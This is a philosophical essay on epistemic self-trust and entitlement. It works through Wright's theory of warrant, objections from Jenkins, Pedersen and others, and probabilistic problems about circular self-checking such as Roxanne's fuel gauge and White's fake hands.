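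Fricker's position also has a difficulty, because checking a doctor's credentials means believing a certificate or a website. Fricker concedes that everyone starts life by uncritically believing what others teach, so a person can check particular informants but cannot base her trust in other people in general on observation. This resembles Alston's conclusion about perception and suggests that some default trust in others is unavoidable in practice. Fricker answers that people can still suspend that trust on a particular occasion. Even young children reject what an adult tells them when it conflicts with what they can see.

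Her reply also applies differently to past and future opinions. People cannot reason for long without relying on their earlier conclusions, so trust in one's past self is largely part of the self-trust that people cannot avoid. The woman can reason without trusting what she will think next year, so to trust those future opinions she needs evidence about how she will form them.

### Relying on one's faculties and trusting oneself

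On Fricker's account, self-trust is reliance on one's faculties without adequate evidence that they are reliable. She contrasts this with the case of a woman who goes on holiday and asks a neighbour to water her garden. The neighbour gives his word and then waters the plants because he knows the woman is counting on him, whereas a faculty such as eyesight has no awareness of being relied on.

A rival view is that people can also trust themselves in much the way they trust the neighbour. A woman about to sign a contract relies on her eyes to read it, but she also decides how carefully to read, and she expects herself to do it properly because she cares about the result. If she skims it and misses something, she may feel that she has let herself down. Both Foley's test and Zagzebski's conscientiousness seem to require this kind of trust, since somebody has to do the checking. A person can also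 lose this trust while her eyesight and memory work perfectly, for example when someone deliberately convinces her that she cannot judge anything for herself.

The two kinds of self-trust are compatible, and people probably need both. Someone who trusts herself as a person is likely to take more care over evidence and to speak up when she knows something. But this does not help with the original problem, because her eyes might still miss every "not" even if she reads the contract carefully.

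### When other people disagree

Suppose two sisters have equally good memories, but the elder remembers their grandmother's front door as green and the younger remembers it as blue. If the elder trusts her sister's memory because it is like her own, she cannot dismiss it just because they disagree. Zagzebski concludes that disagreement is a problem within self-trust, not a conflict between trusting oneself and trusting others. The sisters' disagreement threatens the elder's belief, and finding an equally good witness who remembers a green door would reduce the threat but not remove it.

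According to *Foley's Self-Trust and Religious Disagreement* (2013), Foley thinks people who disagree with a peer (roughly, someone as well placed to judge as they are) should move towards the peer's view, but need not move at all towards a stranger's. The article finds his reasons for dismissing strangers insufficient. I could dismiss a stranger's view because, as far as I can tell, he has got this question wrong, but he could dismiss mine for the same reason. If I had reason to trust him because we are alike, our disagreement seems to count against both of us.

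Fricker avoids this difficulty because she does not think the stranger had any default claim to be trusted. Her rule is to accept an expert's word when one has no firm opinion, and to replace a firm opinion with someone else's only when there is evidence that the other person is more expert. By this rule the elder sister should not switch to blue, but the rule does not settle whether she may remain as sure of green as before.

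Barker (2020), in *Principles of Disagreement, the Practical Case for Epistemic Self-Trust*, finds a tension between principles that require people to revise their beliefs when others disagree and the role of self-trust in everyday life. Someone who backed down whenever an equal disagreed would have few opinions left on controversial subjects. In the sisters' case, though, the elder can stop being sure about the door and still trust her memory in general. She has to trust it, because she relies on it when she recalls that her sister is usually right.

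It also matters how the people who disagree formed their opinions. Zagzebski thinks that many people deserve more trust than one person if they reached their view independently, but perhaps no more than one if they all got it from the same source. If nine cousins say the door was blue because they have all seen the same faded photograph, their agreement adds little to what the photograph shows.

A person's own community may be a poor check on her reasoning. Zagzebski accepts that prejudiced people often cannot find their prejudices however carefully they reflect, and that trusting their community can make things worse, since they may have learned the prejudices there. She argues that communities therefore have to trust one another by default, just as individuals do. This is a problem for Foley's argument from shared influences. People who had the same teachers as I did will tend to agree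 with me even where the teachers were wrong. Someone from a different background is more likely to notice such a mistake, but Foley's argument gives me less reason to trust her because we share fewer influences.

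## Whether entitlement is an epistemic reason or only a practical one

Fricker found that people who cannot do without their faculties have only a weak permission to use them. Wright makes the stronger claim that it is rational to trust the presuppositions of an inquiry, partly because we gain a lot by trusting them if they are true and are no worse off if they are false. This seems an odd way to defend an opinion. Suppose someone offers a woman a box of chocolates if she will accept that the number of stars is even. She likes chocolate and sees no disadvantage in accepting it, so she has a good reason to do so if she can, but the offer is no evidence that the number is even.

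*Entitlement and rationality* (Jenkins 2007) also uses a reward of chocolate to separate practical from epistemic rationality. Jenkins leaves the distinction intuitive at first, because defining epistemic rationality as following the evidence would settle the question against Wright from the start. The Cartesian sceptic challenges only our epistemic rationality. Someone who worries that a demon is feeding her false experiences still has a practical reason to trust her senses, since doing so will help her if they are reliable, and she has no idea what would help her if they are not. So if Wright has shown only that trust is practically rational, the sceptic can agree with him. Jenkins quotes the British philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who made the same complaint in 2005, writing that "we knew that already."

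Wright did not mention the distinction in his 2004 article. Jenkins therefore looks for ways to argue on his behalf that an entitlement makes trust epistemically rational. Her example of something we might be entitled to trust is the claim that our senses mostly put us in touch with the external world.

### Trusting because one has no choice

Perhaps it is not irrational to trust what we cannot help trusting, just as nobody is to blame for what she could not help. Jenkins replies that Wright has not shown this trust to be unavoidable, only that we need it to pursue certain inquiries without irrationally ignoring doubts about their worth. A man who can get a job only by killing someone is not excused for the killing, because he could do without the job. A sceptic can similarly say that we should do without the inquiries.

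This reply would fail if people had an epistemic obligation to inquire, much as Enoch and Schechter think some projects are rationally required. Jenkins doubts there is any one project that everybody must pursue to be rational. Perhaps one rational thinker could use only deduction, and another only inference to the best explanation.

She also denies that an obligation to inquire would make the necessary trust rational. In ethics, it is strange to say that someone has a duty to do what she cannot do, but epistemic standards do not seem to work this way. A man with a paranoid conviction that his neighbours are spying on him may be unable to give it up, but he would still have to give it up to be rational. So rationality might require us to investigate the world and also forbid the trust we need to do so, in which case we could not be fully rational.

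Wright holds that a proper concept of warrant never demands the impossible. If he means the concept we already have, he is denying that anyone could face such demands. If he means a new concept, he has to explain why having the new kind of warrant should reassure people who worried about lacking the old kind. Jenkins adds that Wright's view would not help even if it were correct. If people can always meet their epistemic obligations, then anyone who says we are obliged to investigate the world with confidence is assuming that we can do so rationally. We can do so rationally only if we can rationally trust our senses, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

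Wright also says that a person acquires a warrant whenever she investigates in a fully responsible way, which need not involve checking everything. Jenkins points out that she could check any particular presupposition, so it is unclear which ones she may leave unchecked. A scientist who relies on delicate instruments for years without testing them is not being responsible. Wright's definition of entitlement excludes her, just as it excludes the owner of the bathroom scale. But the definition only specifies which propositions people may trust without evidence, assuming that they may trust any. It doesn't explain why that trust is epistemically rational.

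### Counting true beliefs and false ones

Jenkins thinks that Wright's best chance is to appeal to the benefits of trust, although he told her that he had not intended to. This appeal resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because doing so may make them much better off and cannot make them much worse off. Most philosophers reply that this is a practical reason for believing in God, not an epistemic one. Wright's defender can answer that the benefits of trust are themselves epistemic, since a person who trusts her senses hopes to gain true beliefs rather than eternal happiness. According to *epistemic consequentialism*, whether an attitude is rational depends on the epistemic value of its consequences, so gaining true beliefs would be the right sort of benefit to make trust rational.

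Pedersen (2005), in *Entitlement in mathematics*, a doctoral thesis that Wright supervised, works this idea out in detail. He assumes that a rational person will pursue an inquiry if she trusts its presupposition P, and otherwise will not. If she inquires and P is true, she will form many true beliefs and a few false ones. If she inquires and P is false, she will form many false beliefs and a few true ones. If she does not inquire, she will have only a few of each. To put figures on his argument, let "many" be ten and "few" be one, and count her trust in P as one more truth or error:

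| | P true (truths only) | P false (truths only) | P true (truths minus errors) | P false (truths minus errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust P and inquire | 11 | 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Do neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If only true beliefs matter, trust is the dominant option, just as eating the fruit was for Crusoe. But Pedersen objects that false beliefs must matter too, since otherwise we would do best by believing every proposition. Once we subtract false beliefs, trust does much worse than its alternative if P is false, so it no longer dominates. Wright's dominance argument for induction has the same problem, because it counts the true and useful beliefs people would gain but not the false ones.

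Pedersen then tries replacing dominance with expected value, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. If the probability of P is *p*, the expected value of trusting P is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

This is greater than zero, the value of not trusting P, only if *p* is more than one half. If an error is twice as bad as a truth is good, *p* must be more than two thirds. So the dominance argument, which needs no probabilities, fails if errors count. The argument from expected value can take errors into account, but it requires P to be more likely true than false.

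This requirement is less modest than it may seem, even though most people find it far-fetched that a demon is deceiving them. A person's probabilities are supposed to depend on her evidence, and Wright introduced entitlement because he agreed with the sceptic that we have no evidence for the cornerstones. If we could show that P was probable, we would hardly need an entitlement to trust it. Pedersen concludes that one cannot assume that P is probable in an argument with a sceptic.

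In *Problems for Wright's entitlement theory*, Moretti discusses a later reply that Pedersen published in 2020. Pedersen adds two epistemic goals to those of believing many truths and avoiding error. One is having beliefs that fit together. The other is having beliefs that one can coherently regard as the results of a search for truth, which requires accepting the cornerstones behind them. Someone who trusts her senses achieves all four goals if her senses are reliable, and the two new ones if they are not. Someone who does not trust her senses forms few perceptual beliefs, so she achieves only the goal of avoiding error, whether or not her senses are reliable. Across the two situations, trust achieves six goals and its alternative achieves two.

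Moretti replies that many epistemologists think only truth and the avoidance of error are worth having for their own sake. On their view, coherence is valuable only if it helps us achieve these, and a coherent set of illusions is worth nothing. Trust and its alternative then score two each, so trust has no advantage. Pedersen's second new goal also comes close to assuming what he wants to show. On his account, trusting the cornerstones is valuable partly because it gives us beliefs whose cornerstones we trust. A crystal-gazer could claim the same benefit. Whether the theory lets in too much is a separate question, which Pedersen calls the generality problem in *Entitlements, good and bad*.

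### The goddess and the fairy

Even if someone could show that trust has the best epistemic consequences, it might not follow that trust is epistemically rational. In his thesis, Pedersen considers an oracle who will state truths for two hours if a visitor buys her chocolate. If anything that leads to true beliefs gives us an epistemic reason, the visitor has an epistemic reason to buy chocolate. Pedersen is willing either to accept this or to limit such reasons to attitudes towards propositions. But even with that limit, the oracle might instead ask the visitor to believe that the earth is flat. Pedersen allows that a false belief can promote epistemic value if its consequences are good enough.

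Jenkins illustrates what she thinks is wrong with the approach by imagining a goddess who will make the rest of a woman's intellectual life a great success if the woman believes one false proposition that she has no other reason to accept. It would still be epistemically irrational for the woman to believe it, even if she knew about the goddess's plan.

Jenkins compares this with entering a crossword answer that one has no reason to think is correct, in order to get a goddess's help with all the other clues. This may fill the grid, but it is not good crossword-solving, because the aim of entering a word is to get that particular answer right. She suggests that consequentialists should judge each attitude only by how well it achieves the aim of attitudes of that kind. She argues that the aim of accepting a proposition is to accept something that is probably true given one's situation. Wright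 has said nothing to suggest that the cornerstones are probably true, so he has not shown that accepting them is epistemically rational.

The weakest part of this argument is the word "probably". Jenkins supports it by observing that trust is misplaced if what we trust turns out to be false. This suggests that trust aims at truth, but people can aim at something without evidence that they will achieve it. Reichenbach's fisherman aims to catch fish when he casts his net, although he has no idea whether any are there. Wright could say that trusting a cornerstone is similar. Jenkins would presumably reply that the fisherman's reason for casting his net is practical.

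Elstein and Jenkins (2020), in *The Truth Fairy and the Indirect Epistemic Consequentialist*, bring the example closer to Wright's cases. Their fairy offers many true beliefs to anyone who accepts a certain proposition for which there is no evidence either way. According to Wright, we have no evidence for cornerstones either. If good epistemic consequences are enough to make it rational to trust a cornerstone, they should also make it rational to accept the fairy's offer, and that seems wrong.

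Elstein and Jenkins still suggest a form of consequentialism, but an *indirect* one that respects the demand for evidence while allowing exceptions for anti-sceptical hypotheses, such as that one is not dreaming. Similarly, a moral philosopher might say that we should judge actions by rules, and rules by their consequences, so someone should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. The rule "Accept only what your evidence supports, except for the hypotheses that inquiry depends on" forbids taking the fairy's offer but permits trusting one's senses.

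This gives the right results in both cases, but one has to show that the rule has better consequences with the exception than without it. If our senses are reliable, the exception lets us learn about the world, and if they are not, it gives us a vast number of false beliefs. This is the same choice as in the table above, so the indirect version still seems to need to assume that our senses are probably reliable. A fairy could also reward people for following a rule, such as accepting everything she says on Tuesdays.

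The fairy rewards belief whether or not the proposition is true, whereas trusting our senses brings us many true beliefs only if our senses are reliable. The objection that entitlement is like being paid to believe is therefore somewhat unfair. But a reward for being right is not evidence that one is right. McPherson and Plunkett's criticism of Enoch, that needing a belief does not help to show that it is true, also applies here.

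Wright could accept all this, since he never claimed that an entitlement is a reason to think that a cornerstone is true. He suggested to Jenkins that he meant to remove a worry about whether we can still regard ourselves as rational when the cornerstones are beyond inquiry. His argument that every inquiry takes something for granted helps with that worry, because it shows that careful and careless inquirers both rely on unchecked presuppositions and must differ in some other way. But it doesn't answer a sceptic who asks whether we have any reason to think that our senses are reliable. An entitlement thus seems to be a reason for conducting inquiry in a certain way. Whether to call it "epistemic" is partly a matter of terminology, as Jenkins says, but it isn't the kind of reason the sceptic was asking for.

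### Other explanations of the same trust

If Wright's warrant does not do what he wanted, one might keep the trust but explain it differently. Jakob Ohlhorst makes the smallest change, proposing an *entitlement of cognitive activity* that belongs to thinking and inquiring in general rather than to a particular project. This would help answer Jenkins's reply that people could abandon their inquiries. A person can stop counting books, but deciding to stop thinking would itself require thought, and someone who did stop would no longer have any beliefs to assess as rational or irrational.

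A defender of this entitlement can reply that the sceptic relies on the same trust whenever he argues. That goes further than "this is what we do", because it applies to the sceptic too and implies that he has no alternative. But it doesn't give him a reason to think that the activity leads to truth, and the case of the paranoid man suggests that having no alternative doesn't make an attitude rational. The sceptic could also answer that he is borrowing our ways of thinking to show that they undermine themselves, which Foley said he may do.

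The philosopher Annalisa Coliva, in *Extended Rationality* (2015), agrees with the sceptic that nobody has a warrant of any kind for "there is a material world". Her view lies between the liberal and the conservative ones. Like the conservative, she thinks that experience alone does not warrant a woman's belief that she has hands. The woman must also assume that there is a material world, but Coliva does not think that she needs a warrant for this assumption. Without such assumptions nobody could have evidence for anything outside her own mind, so Coliva holds that making them is part of being rational, as is believing what the evidence supports.

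This doesn't appeal to payoffs, so it avoids the fairy problem. It also lets Coliva reply that the sceptic's idea of rationality is too narrow. When the sceptic complains that we have no reason to believe in a material world, he uses a notion of reasons that comes from a practice built on that belief. However, Wright's objection to treating hinges as rules still has some force, since an assumption could be part of being rational and yet be false.

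Coliva's reply also depends on there being only one such practice. A community might assume that crystal balls reveal a spirit world, and count what they show as evidence. Its members could say that this assumption is part of being rational in their sense. Unless Coliva can explain why their practice is not a form of epistemic rationality at all, she has only described what we do and has not told the sceptic anything about what rationality requires.

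In *Epistemic Angst* (2015), Pritchard goes further than Coliva by denying that our deepest commitments are open to rational assessment. He holds that each person is committed to the view that her beliefs are not radically and fundamentally mistaken, and that more specific certainties, such as "I have hands" in normal circumstances, express this general commitment. Because nobody arrives at the general commitment by reasoning and no argument can dislodge it, Pritchard thinks it is not a belief in the sense that matters for rationally supported knowledge, although people are completely certain of it.

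This lets him keep a version of closure without needing an unearned warrant. The principle he defends applies to someone who forms a new belief by deducing it from something she knows. Suppose a woman who knows that she is reading a newspaper deduces that she is not a brain in a vat. She was already committed to that conclusion independently of the deduction, so she has not formed a belief on the basis of it, and the principle, though true, does not apply to her. Wright, by contrast, has to say that she is warranted in accepting the conclusion and explain what kind of warrant she has.

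Pritchard answers the sceptic that people can assess any of their beliefs only by holding others fixed. He therefore thinks it is impossible to assess all our beliefs at once, although the sceptic sees this as a more thorough version of what a careful person does. If Pritchard is right, his answer does much more than describe what we do, because the sceptic has asked for something that no thinker could provide. But a sceptic might reply that this is just what he concluded. Pritchard allows that people who understand their situation may feel something like vertigo, as one can on a high ledge without being in danger of falling.

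On Pritchard's view, a person can still have reasons for or against some kinds of self-trust. If a woman learns that she has been seeing double, she can assess her eyesight by relying on other things she takes for granted, and may find that she should not trust it. But if he is right, nothing could give her a reason for or against her certainty that she isn't wrong about almost everything.

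## What entitlement might let through

A person can have an entitlement without earning it, gathering evidence for it, or even knowing that she has it. Young children can therefore have entitlements, and philosophers can appeal to them to answer a sceptic, but this raises the question of who else might claim one. Pedersen calls this the *generality problem*. He thinks that Wright's theory protects ordinary inquiry but also seems to support projects that most people would consider crazy.

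### A sect that consults its dreams

Imagine an isolated sect whose members believe that their dead ancestors speak to them in dreams. Every morning they ask what the ancestors said, and answer by recalling their dreams. In Wright's terms this is a cognitive project, and one of its presuppositions is "my dreams last night came from the ancestors". Wright sets two conditions for being entitled to trust this presupposition. A member must have no sufficient reason to doubt it, and any justification she could give for it must rely on things that are no more secure.

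Whether she meets these conditions depends on what the dreams are about. If the ancestors tell her when it will rain, anyone can count how often they are right, so she fails the second condition, as did the man who predicted races with dice.

Now suppose the ancestors speak only about the dead, for example to say which of them are at peace. Nobody can check these dreams against the facts. As long as the dreams agree with one another, the villagers have no obvious reason to distrust them. If a woman wonders whether last night's dream was genuine, she can only ask the ancestors in another dream, which is no more secure than the first. So she seems to meet both conditions.

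Wright answered a similar problem about modal intuition by saying that people may be entitled to trust a faculty but not a theory of what it detects. So perhaps the woman may trust that her ability to receive messages was working last night, but not that there are any ancestors to send them, which would leave the sect entitled to very little. But "there is a material world" is also a claim about what exists, and Wright could defend it only by suggesting that every thinker needs some conception of what exists while nobody is perceiving it.

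Using this need to exclude the ancestral spirits would also exclude our entitlement to believe that other people have minds. The villagers already believe in matter, which gives them the conception they need, so the spirits are an extra. Other people's minds are an extra too. In the symposium by Wright and Davies, Wright remarks that Lewis's other worlds are to most people's picture of reality what other minds are to the picture of a solipsist, who believes that only his own mind exists.

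Wright could also appeal to his requirement that an entitlement not compromise a person's legitimate standards. Trust in the presuppositions of inquiry is supposed to meet this requirement because it is integral to inquiry. But it is hard to interpret "integral to inquiry" in a way that excludes the sect's presupposition and keeps the ordinary ones. If it means that all inquiry depends on the presupposition, then "my eyes are working" fails too, since a blind mathematician can inquire without it. If it means that a particular inquiry depends on the presupposition, then the sect's passes, because nobody can consult the ancestors without trusting that they are there. The best reply may be to borrow Enoch and Schechter's idea that some projects are rationally required. People have to find out about their surroundings, but someone who never asks whether the dead are at peace does not seem irrational.

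### The man with a radio in his tooth

Suppose a deluded man believes that a filling in his tooth picks up messages from a spy agency. His dentist X-rays it and finds an ordinary filling. Under Wright's first condition, he loses his entitlement if he has sufficient reason for doubt, whether or not he feels any, so the X-ray should end it even if it doesn't change his mind.

He will probably reply that the dentist works for the agency. He could check this by going to another dentist in another town, but he will then say that she works for the agency too. He can claim that every check relies on something less secure than the messages. If "secure" refers to how confident he feels, he is right, and no check can correct his delusion. If it refers to how good his grounds are, he is wrong, but then Wright has to explain which grounds are better before anyone can use his theory to decide who is entitled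 to what.

One could also accept that the theory lets some strange beliefs through, and argue that this is less bad than it sounds. In the 2004 symposium, Wright compares beliefs with actions. A person can act in good conscience and still do harm because of circumstances she could not have known about. Similarly, she can form a belief with complete intellectual integrity while using an unreliable method. Wright thinks integrity and reliability both matter, but an entitlement secures only integrity. A girl who grows up in the valley and never meets an outsider may be entitled to trust her dreams, in the sense that nobody could fairly call her irrational, but that does not make her beliefs true or even likely to be true.

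This seems right about the girl but is less satisfying about the elders, who burn every letter from outside. Wright's first condition covers only the reasons a person has, so the elders might seem to keep their entitlement by destroying the evidence against it. He can reply that warrant requires a fully responsible investigation, and theirs is not. But if the girl and a careful astronomer can both have a clear conscience, then an entitlement does not show that the astronomer's trust is better placed than hers. Wright had hoped his theory would give science more rational authority than tarot cards.

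### Leaching

Even if only the right propositions qualify, trusting them may achieve less than Wright wants. He holds that people can know ordinary things, such as that it is snowing, while merely trusting that there is a material world. This raises the question of why they do not merely trust that it is snowing too. Wright calls this the problem of *leaching*, and compares it to damp rising from the foundations of a house into its walls.

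The philosopher Sebastiano Moruzzi put a sharper version to him. It consists of three claims that all seem plausible:

1. If we run a risk in accepting that there is a material world, we run a risk in accepting that it is snowing.
2. We do run a risk in accepting that there is a material world, because we have no evidence for it.
3. We know that it is snowing.

Knowledge is supposed to exclude risk, so the three claims seem to conflict. Wright rejects the first of them. By "risk" he means accepting something without knowledge of it or evidence for it. A woman who sees snow through her window may have excellent evidence that it is snowing. If she has no evidence for a material world, the risk carries over to her further belief that her experience is good evidence of snow, not to her belief that it is snowing.

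In 2014 he added that claim 1 is equivalent to saying that if we run no such risk about the snow, we run none about the material world. This assumes that anyone who has knowledge of a proposition, or evidence for it, also has the same for whatever it entails. His theory had already given up that assumption, though it kept closure for warrant in general.

This reply works for Wright's kind of risk, but "risk" can also mean the chance of being wrong, and that does pass from the foundations to everything that depends on them. It cannot be snowing unless there is a material world, so any chance that there is no material world is also a chance that it isn't snowing. Someone who is 95% confident that there is a material world cannot coherently be 99% confident that it is snowing. If people are to be as sure of ordinary things as they normally are, their trust in the foundations has to involve at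 least as much confidence.

Wright admits that his reply has a drawback. If a woman merely trusts that there is a material world, then she also merely trusts that her senses give her knowledge of it. She may know that it is snowing without knowing that she knows it. He thinks the same is true of logic. A mathematician who proves a theorem knows that it is true, but since she is only entitled to trust the basic rules of inference, she is at best entitled to claim that she knows it.

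Wright thinks we can accept this. Suppose a witness tells a court that she knows the car was blue. She is assuring the jurors that they can safely rely on her, which is useful if she has ruled out the mistakes they might worry about, such as bad light. She doesn't need to have ruled out the possibility that there are no cars, because the jurors trust that there are. A sceptic may feel that he has won something, since he was challenging people's right to claim knowledge. Wright, who describes his whole strategy as damage limitation, answers that they keep this right, although it rests on trust.

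### Alchemy

Martin Davies raised the opposite worry in the same symposium. A person who has evidence that she has hands can infer that there is a material world. If she began by merely trusting that there is one, she now seems to have evidence for it. Davies calls this *epistemic alchemy* because it would turn mere trust into justified belief.

He thinks it is impossible if Wright is correct about when warrant transmits, and illustrates this with an example Wright used in 1985. A visitor to a foreign country sees Jones write an X on a piece of paper. Normally this would be good evidence that Jones has voted, and if he has voted, there must be an election. But in this country people hold election drills as often as people elsewhere hold fire drills. The X is evidence of a vote only if the visitor has some other reason to think this is a real election, so she cannot use it to find out that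 an election is taking place.

Davies thinks this fits poorly with how we ordinarily manage beliefs. A person who notices a consequence of something she believes for good reasons should normally believe the consequence or reconsider the original belief. If she may only trust that there is an election, perhaps she should only trust that Jones has voted. Wright replies that she had already committed herself to there being an election when she took the X as evidence of a vote, so she ought to accept that there is one without having to infer it from the vote.

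Aidan McGlynn argued in *On Epistemic Alchemy* (2014) that this position is unstable. His argument, which John Hawthorne had given earlier, goes roughly as follows:

1. If I have evidence that here is a hand, I have the same evidence for "here is a hand or there is a material world". (Similarly, evidence that Ann is in Paris is evidence that she is in Paris or Rome.)
2. If there is a hand, there is a material world. So the "or" statement is true in exactly the same circumstances as "there is a material world".
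3. If I can see that two statements are true in exactly the same circumstances, evidence for one is evidence for the other.
4. So my evidence that here is a hand is evidence that there is a material world.

One could deny step 3 on the grounds that such statements can still carry different information, and Wesley Holliday has worked out a view of this kind. But McGlynn has another version of the argument that does not need step 3. Before I look at my hand, I am entitled to trust that there is a material world, so I have a warrant but no evidence for the "or" statement. When I look, I get evidence that here is a hand, and by step 1 this is also evidence for the "or" statement, which I previously only trusted.

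Wright concedes that a kind of alchemy occurs, but he denies that the new evidence gives anyone a reason to be more confident. Suppose a logician has proved a theorem, and a well-meaning but less able colleague tells her that he has proved it too. She has gained some evidence, but the theorem is no more credible than before. The material world is unusual in that even a person's first evidence for it makes no difference to how confident she should be.

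Wright supports this with some figures, which we can apply to a woman who is about to look into a pen at a zoo. She is 50% confident that the animals are zebras, and 95% confident that they are not mules that somebody has painted to look like zebras:

| | Before she looks | After she sees stripes |
|---|---|---|
| They are zebras | 0.50 | Higher, but at most 0.95 |
| They are not painted mules | 0.95 | At most 0.95 |
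| They are zebras or they are not painted mules | 0.95 | At most 0.95 |

The last figure does not rise, even though one half of the "or" statement has become more probable. Zebras are not painted mules, so the 0.95 already includes every case in which the animals are zebras. The last figure could rise only if the first went above 0.95. Wright thinks this cannot happen, because the look of the animals cannot support a belief more strongly than she has independent reason to rely on it.

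Painted mules would look just like zebras, so it may still seem odd that she can get visual evidence that the animals are not painted mules. Wright replies that she has no visual evidence against invisible disguises as such. But the animals' appearance is evidence that they are zebras, and so that they are not mules, painted or unpainted.

Wright now allows that people can have evidence for the cornerstones, so he no longer has to deny that evidence for a proposition is evidence for what it entails. But he maintains that evidence for a cornerstone has force only for someone who already has reason to trust it.

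### Roxanne's fuel gauge

The limit on what new evidence can do matters most when someone uses a source to check itself. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) retells a well-known example that Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000. Roxanne has no reason to think her car's fuel gauge is reliable, and no other way to find out how much fuel is in the tank. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She believes the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. She does the same for nine more days, then infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable.

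In 2002, Stewart Cohen called the general difficulty for the liberal view *the problem of easy knowledge*. If a source can give people knowledge before they have any reason to think it reliable, they seem able to learn that it is reliable without really checking it. They could also look at a red wall and infer that it is not a white wall under red light, although the two would look the same.

Barnett looks for the place where Roxanne goes wrong. Her reasoning has four steps:

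1. She is justified in believing that the tank is full on the first day.
2. So she is justified in believing that the gauge was right that day.
3. The same is true of the other days, so she is justified in believing that it made no mistakes in ten days.
4. So she is justified in believing that it is reliable.

To stop her at step 2, we would have to say she may believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full while staying undecided about whether the gauge is right.

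Small risks of error add up at step 3, but ten days are too few for this to matter. A gauge that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 99% chance of being right ten times in a row. The risks matter more when there are many more claims, as for a reader who believes each claim in a long book but expects to find a mistake somewhere.

Step 4 is also hard to reject. If the gauge has five possible readings and gives them at random, its chance of being right ten times in a row is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If Roxanne believes that the gauge has made no mistakes, she can hardly still wonder whether its readings are random.

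Barnett therefore rejects step 1. Roxanne had no right to believe even the first reading, because she had no prior reason to think the gauge was reliable. On his diagnosis, it is a mistake to believe a questionable source about anything, and using it to learn about itself is no worse than using it to learn about something else.

He extends this to degrees of confidence. Suppose a barometer can read only "high" or "low", and its owner thinks it equally likely that it is always right and that it gives random readings. The chance that a reading is right is then

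½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

Barnett calls this the barometer's *expected reliability*, and argues that, without other relevant evidence, she should be 75% confident of whatever it reads. If she does this, she can take a thousand readings without becoming any more confident in the barometer, because a working one and a random one are equally likely to read "low". If she is 90% confident of each reading, she will have to consider the barometer more reliable than her evidence supports.

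A person can make the same mistake with a source she knows to be good. If a barometer is equally likely to be 95% reliable or perfectly reliable, its owner should be 97.5% confident of each reading. If she treats the readings as certain, after a hundred days she will conclude, without justification, that the barometer is perfect. So even someone who is right to trust her eyesight cannot show in this way that it is more reliable than she had reason to think.

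### Asking a source about itself

Roxanne never asks the gauge whether it is reliable, whereas Reid's example was about asking a man whether he is honest. Barnett shows that the answer to such a question can sometimes be evidence. He imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor meets a man who is equally likely to be either, and asks him whether he is a knight. The question is useful because the man might say no. Every knight will say yes, but only half of the fools will, so a yes raises the chance that he is a knight from a half to two thirds.

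The answer becomes useless if he could just as easily be a knave, who always answers incorrectly, because a knave will also say that he is a knight. "Yes" then makes it equally more likely that the man is a knight and that he is a knave, so the visitor has no more reason to rely on him than before. Similarly, it would not have helped Descartes to find that reason supports its own reliability, because a faculty that a demon had designed to go wrong could be expected to support itself too.

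### Real hands and fake hands

In *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006), Roger White used probabilities to raise a similar problem for the liberal view of perception. To put figures on his argument, suppose a woman is about to look at the end of a stranger's sleeve. She thinks there is a 70% chance that she will find a real hand there, a 1% chance that she will find a perfect fake, and a 29% chance that the sleeve will be empty. She looks, and sees what appears to be a hand. This rules out the empty sleeve, so she has to divide her confidence between the other two possibilities in the ratio 70 to 1:

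| | Before she looks | After she sees what looks like a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Real hand | 0.700 | 0.70 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.986 |
| Perfect fake | 0.010 | 0.01 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.014 |
| Empty sleeve | 0.290 | 0 |

Looking has made a real hand much more likely, but it has also made a fake slightly more likely. She therefore cannot have learned by looking that the hand is not a fake. She is also less confident now that there is a real hand (0.986) than she was at the start that there was no fake (0.990). If she now has good enough reason to believe there is a real hand, she must have had at least as good a reason to believe there was no fake before she looked. This is roughly what the conservative says about the presuppositions of perception.

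A liberal can accept the arithmetic. It implies that the woman should have been confident from the start that there was no fake, but not that her experience supports her belief *because* she was confident. The liberal might add that a small child who has never thought of fake hands does not assign any probability to them. So White's argument does not refute every form of liberalism, but it counts against the claim that one can rule out a perfect fake just by looking.

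It also affects Wright's concession to McGlynn. Suppose only zebras and painted mules would look like zebras. When the woman at the zoo sees stripes, her confidence that the animals are zebras should rise from 0.50 to 0.50 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.91. But her confidence that they are not painted mules should fall from 0.95 to 0.91, and so should her confidence in the "or" statement. If evidence for a statement has to make it more probable, step 1 of McGlynn's argument is false, and Wright did not need to accept any alchemy. If evidence only has to leave the statement probable enough to believe, step 1 may be true, but then most of that probability comes from the confidence she had before she looked.

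### Using eyesight to check eyesight

Wright's theory gives the right result about Roxanne's gauge. She is not entitled to trust it without evidence, because she could check it with a dipstick, whose accuracy is more secure. She may still be entitled to trust her eyes. Suppose she is, and that she looks at ten apples and reasons each time, "This looks red; it is red; so my eyes were right." She is then justified in believing that each apple is red, and Barnett's argument suggests that she is therefore justified in believing that her eyes made no mistakes. On Wright's view this reasoning is harmless but useless, because she had to trust her eyes before she looked at the first apple, and looking at ten gives her no reason to trust them more.

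Barnett leaves room for a more hopeful view, on which a person may rely on her own faculties, though not on gauges or other people, without a prior reason to think them reliable. His diagnosis of circularity would then imply that there is no further objection to using those faculties to verify themselves. He only sketches this view, and anyone defending it would have to explain why White's calculation applies to gauges but not to eyes.

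Even if Barnett is right that a faculty can help to verify itself, a check is useful only if the faculty could fail it. The woman who tested her memory against a diary got 26 dinners right out of 30. If she had marked her list by asking herself whether each answer matched what she remembered, she would probably have scored 30, and so would someone with a terrible memory. Trusting her memory permits her to believe that she had soup on the ninth and to check this in the diary, but not to count her recollection of the soup as proof that she remembered correctly.

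## Whether the entitlement covers moral reflection

The woman who tested her memory could check it against her diary, but there seems to be nothing similar to check moral judgments against. Suppose another woman has promised to drive her brother to the airport early on Saturday. On Friday evening, a friend who lives two hours away and whose father has just died asks her to come and stay the night. She thinks about how much the promise matters, remembers that her brother could take a taxi, and imagines how he and her friend would each feel if she let them down. She notices that she is cross with her brother about something else and tries to discount this. She decides that she may break the promise if she pays for the taxi.

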